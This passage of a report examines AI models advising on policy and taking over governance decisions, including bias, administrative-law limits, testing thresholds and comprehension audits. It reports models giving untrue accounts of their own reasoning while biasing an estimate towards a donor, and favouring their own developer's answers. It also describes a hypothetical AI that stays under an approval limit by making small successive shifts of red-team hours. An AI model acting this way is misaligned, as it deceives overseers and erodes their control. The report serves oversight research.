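Even the second row may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overvalued AI, so institutes that used different models could still all make that mistake.

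### Which remedies work?

Finke and Casper suggest that researchers use models from more than one company on politically sensitive subjects. They didn't test this, but it should help with favouritism towards a single developer. It would do much less about a bias towards AI in general or against a rule that all developers dislike.

Comparing models can also show that a conclusion depends on the choice of model. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large each play a regulator, a developer and a user in a simple game. When users could see the regulator's record before deciding whether to trust AI, GPT-4o's players tended towards trust, strict regulation and safe development, while Mistral Large's showed little trust. Both models are now old, but a think tank that had used only one of them would have missed the disagreement.

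An institute can also ask each question in opposite framings, or swap one company's name for another's. Researchers have used both techniques to detect bias, but that doesn't show that the techniques improve advice. If the recommendation changes, the institute knows it can't rely on either answer. If it stays the same, both answers may still share the same bias. Swapping names also doesn't work for questions that name no company, such as one about liability for all AI developers.

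Some evidence supports having a separate model review drafts. Finke and Casper used models from all seven companies to score answers, and detected no favouritism by the models towards their own companies. But the models were following a detailed scoring guide, which is easier than noticing that a study is missing from a literature review.

Hiding information that the reviewer doesn't need also helps. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to choose the best of several answers, which were all written by one model but attributed to different models. On everyday questions, each agent preferred answers with its own company's label to those with its rival's. Telling the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

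Giving a model a neutral role looks less promising. Fu and colleagues assigned left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas to five models. The personas changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far the models then shifted in response to users' opinions and labels.

Models' disclosures of bias are unreliable. When the job offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers, but most other models almost never mentioned one. In the giraffe test, Claude models often stated in their reasoning that they were ignoring the donation, even as they adjusted the estimate until it reached the favorable side.

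None of these studies tested disclosure by institutes, and South Africa's experience shows that people don't always admit to using AI. But a think tank could easily state which models it used, for which steps, and whether a person reached the conclusion separately. An MP with five such statements could at least estimate how many of the analyses were independent.

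## Delegating governance decisions to AI

Parts of the US government have considered delegating more to AI than writing advice for others to act on. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, proposed in 2025 to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, cites a report that transportation officials thought Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of drafting regulations. His later article, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), criticises agencies for trying to use AI to undo rules with hardly any human oversight.

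In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks which decisions about AI could safely go to AI systems, and on what terms. He looks for answers in administrative law, the rules that control government agencies, and presents the result as a starting point.

### What agencies have to do

A legislature that wants cleaner air creates an agency because it doesn't employ enough chemists. The agency's staff soon know more than the legislators who created it and the judges who review its work. They may also drift from the agency's purpose, for example by growing too close to the industry they regulate. Caputo expects both problems with AI, since overseers may not understand its decisions or know whether it is pursuing their goals.

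American law therefore limits what Congress can delegate to an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", a purpose clear enough to guide its work, and on major questions it must be very explicit about what the agency may do. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. Some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might need human designers, or at least close human instruction and oversight.

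An agency must also give the true reasons for its decision, and it can't replace them with better ones after somebody sues. Judges may not know the right limit on soot, but they can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and explained its choice. *The Death of Administrative Law* describes how such procedures let Congress use expertise it lacks while holding the agency to the considerations Congress chose.

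Finally, the agency publishes a proposed rule and responds to significant comments before finalising it. People who live near a factory, for example, may know things the agency doesn't, and letting them take part can make the result more legitimate. Caputo would require an AI to consider and answer comments too. Raso (2025, *AI-Generated Regulation*) found that the number of comments on each side had too much influence on rules drafted by AI, which is a serious weakness when anyone can generate thousands of comments. Newer models may do better. Raso saw more promise in using AI to summarise comments, which is close to what the UK's Consult tool does.

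### Setting a threshold for testing

One of Caputo's examples is deciding when an AI company should run a comprehensive evaluation of a model's risks. The threshold for running one is less final than the critical threshold he might leave to humans, because it triggers more testing rather than setting how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company gives every new version of its model a quick test, scored from 0 to 100, and runs a three-week evaluation if the score reaches a set threshold. It has put 40 earlier versions through both, and the evaluation found eight of them dangerous. An AI works out what would have happened with different thresholds.

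| Score that triggers the full evaluation | Versions evaluated | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 of 40 | 0 of 8 |
| 60 | 14 of 40 | 1 of 8 |
| 70 | 9 of 40 | 3 of 8 |

"Choose a sensible threshold" would be a bad instruction, because it would let the AI decide how many dangerous versions may skip the evaluation. A better one would be "Find the highest score at which no more than 5% of dangerous versions would skip the evaluation, and report how sure you are." The records can't show that any of these scores meets the 5% limit. Even a threshold of 50, which missed none of the eight dangerous versions, could have a true miss rate of up to about 31% (at 95% confidence).

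A person would choose the 5% limit and accept or reject the AI's proposal. Raising the trigger from 50 to 60 would have saved 24 weeks of testing and let one dangerous version through. The AI can calculate both figures, but no calculation can determine how many weeks of saved testing would justify letting that version through.

### Allocating testing hours

Caputo also considers having an AI allocate red-teamers, the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company never has enough of them, and an AI could combine far more data than a manager could on where the risks might be. He would require the AI to explain its allocation and a person to approve any very large shift.

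Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of testing for each release, 300 of them for biological risks. It tells an AI to find the most serious flaws before release, and a manager must approve any change of more than 100 hours. The AI moves 90 hours from biology to cybersecurity because the biology testers have found nothing lately. It moves another 90 hours for each of the next two releases, which leaves biology with 30 hours without a manager having approved any of the changes. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the allocation.

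The AI's reason is also weaker than it looks, since testers may find nothing because the model is safe or because they are looking in the wrong place. The company could check the AI's choices by assigning 100 of the hours at random. If testers found more serious flaws per hour in the random hours than in the hours the AI assigned, the manager would have good reason to intervene. A testing threshold is harder to check this way, because the company learns nothing about the versions that skip the full evaluation unless it evaluates some of them anyway.

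### Where the analogy weakens

A duty to give true reasons is of little use if nobody can tell whether the reasons are true. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that an official who asks a model to justify a safety standard may be unable to confirm that the answer reflects the model's actual reasoning. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence* describes ChatGPT recommending a stricter US limit on ozone and giving plausible reasons, which drew on the large body of existing writing about the subject. It concludes that the head of the environmental agency could not lawfully issue a rule based on those answers alone. In the giraffe experiment, Claude models often wrote untrue accounts of their own reasoning.

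Officials' reasons aren't transparent either. In a later article, Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgments. He suggests testing an AI's stated reasons against its behaviour in similar cases. The company with the red-teaming AI could rerun the allocation after adding three serious biological flaws to the data. If the AI still gave biology the same reduced hours, the lack of findings probably wasn't the real reason for the cut. This test is hard to run on an official, who would remember the first decision.

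Agencies also have legal duties that a model lacks. A court can strike down an agency's rule, and officials can lose their jobs. A model can't be penalized in these ways, so the duties stay with whoever uses it. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that one of the US government's tools, SweetREX, runs mainly on Gemini. The government therefore probably doesn't fully understand how Gemini was trained, but an agency that uses the tool to make rules must still explain its own deliberation.

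Both examples above concern companies, which further weakens the analogy. Courts enforce administrative law against agencies, but they don't review a company's testing threshold as they would an agency's rule. A regulator or an outside auditor would have to do that review. Otherwise the company would write the rules for its AI and also judge whether the AI had followed them.

Even for agencies, the law may offer less protection than it seems. Jones and Ünel think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the final rule includes an assessment of the evidence, answers to the main comments and a coherent explanation. They add that choosing among three AI-drafted standards, each with its advantages and disadvantages, is probably safer legally than adopting a single AI proposal without further explanation. But the official would still see only the standards the model drafted, which might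 not include a stricter one. Officials could guard against this by listing their own options before looking at the model's.

### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Caputo makes a more optimistic argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Governments have become more capable by becoming more complicated, which makes it harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow what they do. Because judges couldn't evaluate the substance of decisions, they enforced procedures, and the procedures accumulated. Revising one number in the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

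AI could make such a decision much easier to understand. Suppose a rule costs $900 million a year and saves 100 lives. It passes a cost-benefit test if the agency values each life at $10 million but fails at $8 million. A legislator's aide could ask an AI to find that assumption in the 200 pages and show how changing it affects the result. Without AI, the aide might never find the assumption or test it.

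Caputo proposes three changes to the law to go with this:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on, recording its purpose, test results and updates, and who is responsible for it.
- If an update substantially changed the results, for instance by refusing many more benefit claims, the agency would have to treat it as a change to the rule itself.
- Courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set standards for testing its AI and an independent auditor had confirmed this. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw.

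He acknowledges that the plan works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what people are overseeing. If audits get more expensive just as fast, the dossier just adds more paperwork.

The explanations also have to be fair. Caputo acknowledges that an agency could build a chatbot that emphasised the benefits of the agency's preferred option, and suggests that an independent body check samples of the output. Even fair explanations help only if readers notice when something is wrong.

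### Does human review catch the errors?

People often defer to automated recommendations even when their job is to check them, a tendency known as automation bias. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less. The paper also cites recent randomised experiments in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were then worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who learned without it. Relying on AI for the work may therefore keep people from acquiring the skills to check it. None of these experiments tested officials who review policy advice.

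In the same paper, Bodkin and colleagues present new data on code review from 2,135 public software projects, mostly in AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors' median code output rose by 183%. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share reviewed fell from about half to under 30%.

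These figures suggest that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but the number of comments doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Some of the extra code may be routine and need little discussion. The researchers could also detect only part of the AI use, so their comparison of the two kinds of change is rough.

The UK transport department's consultation tool provides weaker evidence from inside government. It scored much higher when reviewers started from its output, which suggests that they accepted some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

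Caputo suggests monitoring how often officials override an AI. An official who never does so, or who seems to do so at random, probably isn't reviewing anything. But the override rate alone can be misleading. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An official who carefully chooses 50 recommendations to override has the same override rate as one who chooses 50 at random.

| | Careful official | Random official | No review |
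|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 47.5 | 0 |
| **Wrong decisions at the end** | **20** | **95** | **50** |

Both officials override 5% of recommendations, but the one who does so at random nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions on average. An agency could tell them apart by mixing in recommendations it knows to be right or wrong and counting each official's mistakes.

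### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they approve. Their audits, which they described in October 2026, are for staff at AI companies who are responsible for a piece of research or software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so the people responsible for a change may never have read it. An audit would work like this:

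1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, at random or because there are signs that people have stopped looking closely.
2. They study it without telling the people responsible.
3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, and ask how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. Staff can use software to display the work, but not to produce answers.
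4. They grade the group's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

For each important part, someone in the group must be able to answer for it, though no one person has to know everything. The staff don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

In a hypothetical example, a team has built software that ranks newly trained models and automatically passes the top one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens if a training run stops early, and the leader says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. The software actually replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though a colleague had reviewed every change to the code.

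After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause normally continues during the appeal. The company must not punish individuals, partly so that they don't hide what they don't know.

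A fairly small number of random audits would detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. No company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade or whether staff could pass by cramming. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months and about 1,000 hours of auditors' time.

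A regulator could adapt the method for governance decisions. Auditors might ask the person who approved the testing threshold why they chose 50 instead of 60, and when the 40 earlier versions would be a poor guide to the next one. Someone who couldn't answer would have merely signed what the AI proposed. A person could still answer well after making a bad choice. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because they understand what was done and can discuss its weaknesses.

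### Better decisions and legitimate ones

People may belong in a decision because they improve it, or because it needs their authority to be legitimate. Someone who checks the AI's count of the dangerous versions that were missed is there to improve the decision. If AI became reliably better than the person at counting, the check would waste time, and a careless checker would do harm.

Choosing how many dangerous versions may skip the evaluation, by contrast, puts some people at risk for the benefit of others. Reasonable people disagree about such choices, so someone the public can hold to account has to make them. More accurate AI doesn't change this, just as a pollster who could predict every vote would not make elections unnecessary. Caputo also holds that trade-offs between values need democratic approval however capable the AI is. He thinks AI can do much more of the routine work of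 applying settled criteria to individual cases. For contested choices, he would have it set out the options and who gains or loses from each. If the AI makes the choice itself, a political judgment may look like a technical result.

An official's approval gives a decision little legitimacy if the official doesn't understand the choice. Voters can remove a minister who approves whatever an AI recommends, but they would be judging her for a decision she never really made. Comprehension audits could therefore still be useful after AI becomes more accurate than the people it advises.

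Who holds the authority also matters. Caputo suggests that an accountable person might have to accept or reject the AI's threshold. In a company, that person would be an employee, who would answer for the decision internally, but the people a dangerous model could harm never authorized the company to decide for them. A legislature could set the highest acceptable miss rate and leave the company's AI to find a threshold score that meets it.

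Legislatures could also pass laws delegating some value judgments to AI, as they already do with agencies. Automatability triggers, which delay a rule until a suitable compliance tool exists, are a much narrower kind of advance permission. In both cases the authority still comes from the legislature, which must be able to take the power back and so needs officials who can do the work without AI. The developers who used AI in the experiments learned less, and if officials learn their jobs with AI, withdrawing the power could leave nobody able to exercise it. Better AI could make this more likely, because officials would have fewer chances to practise.
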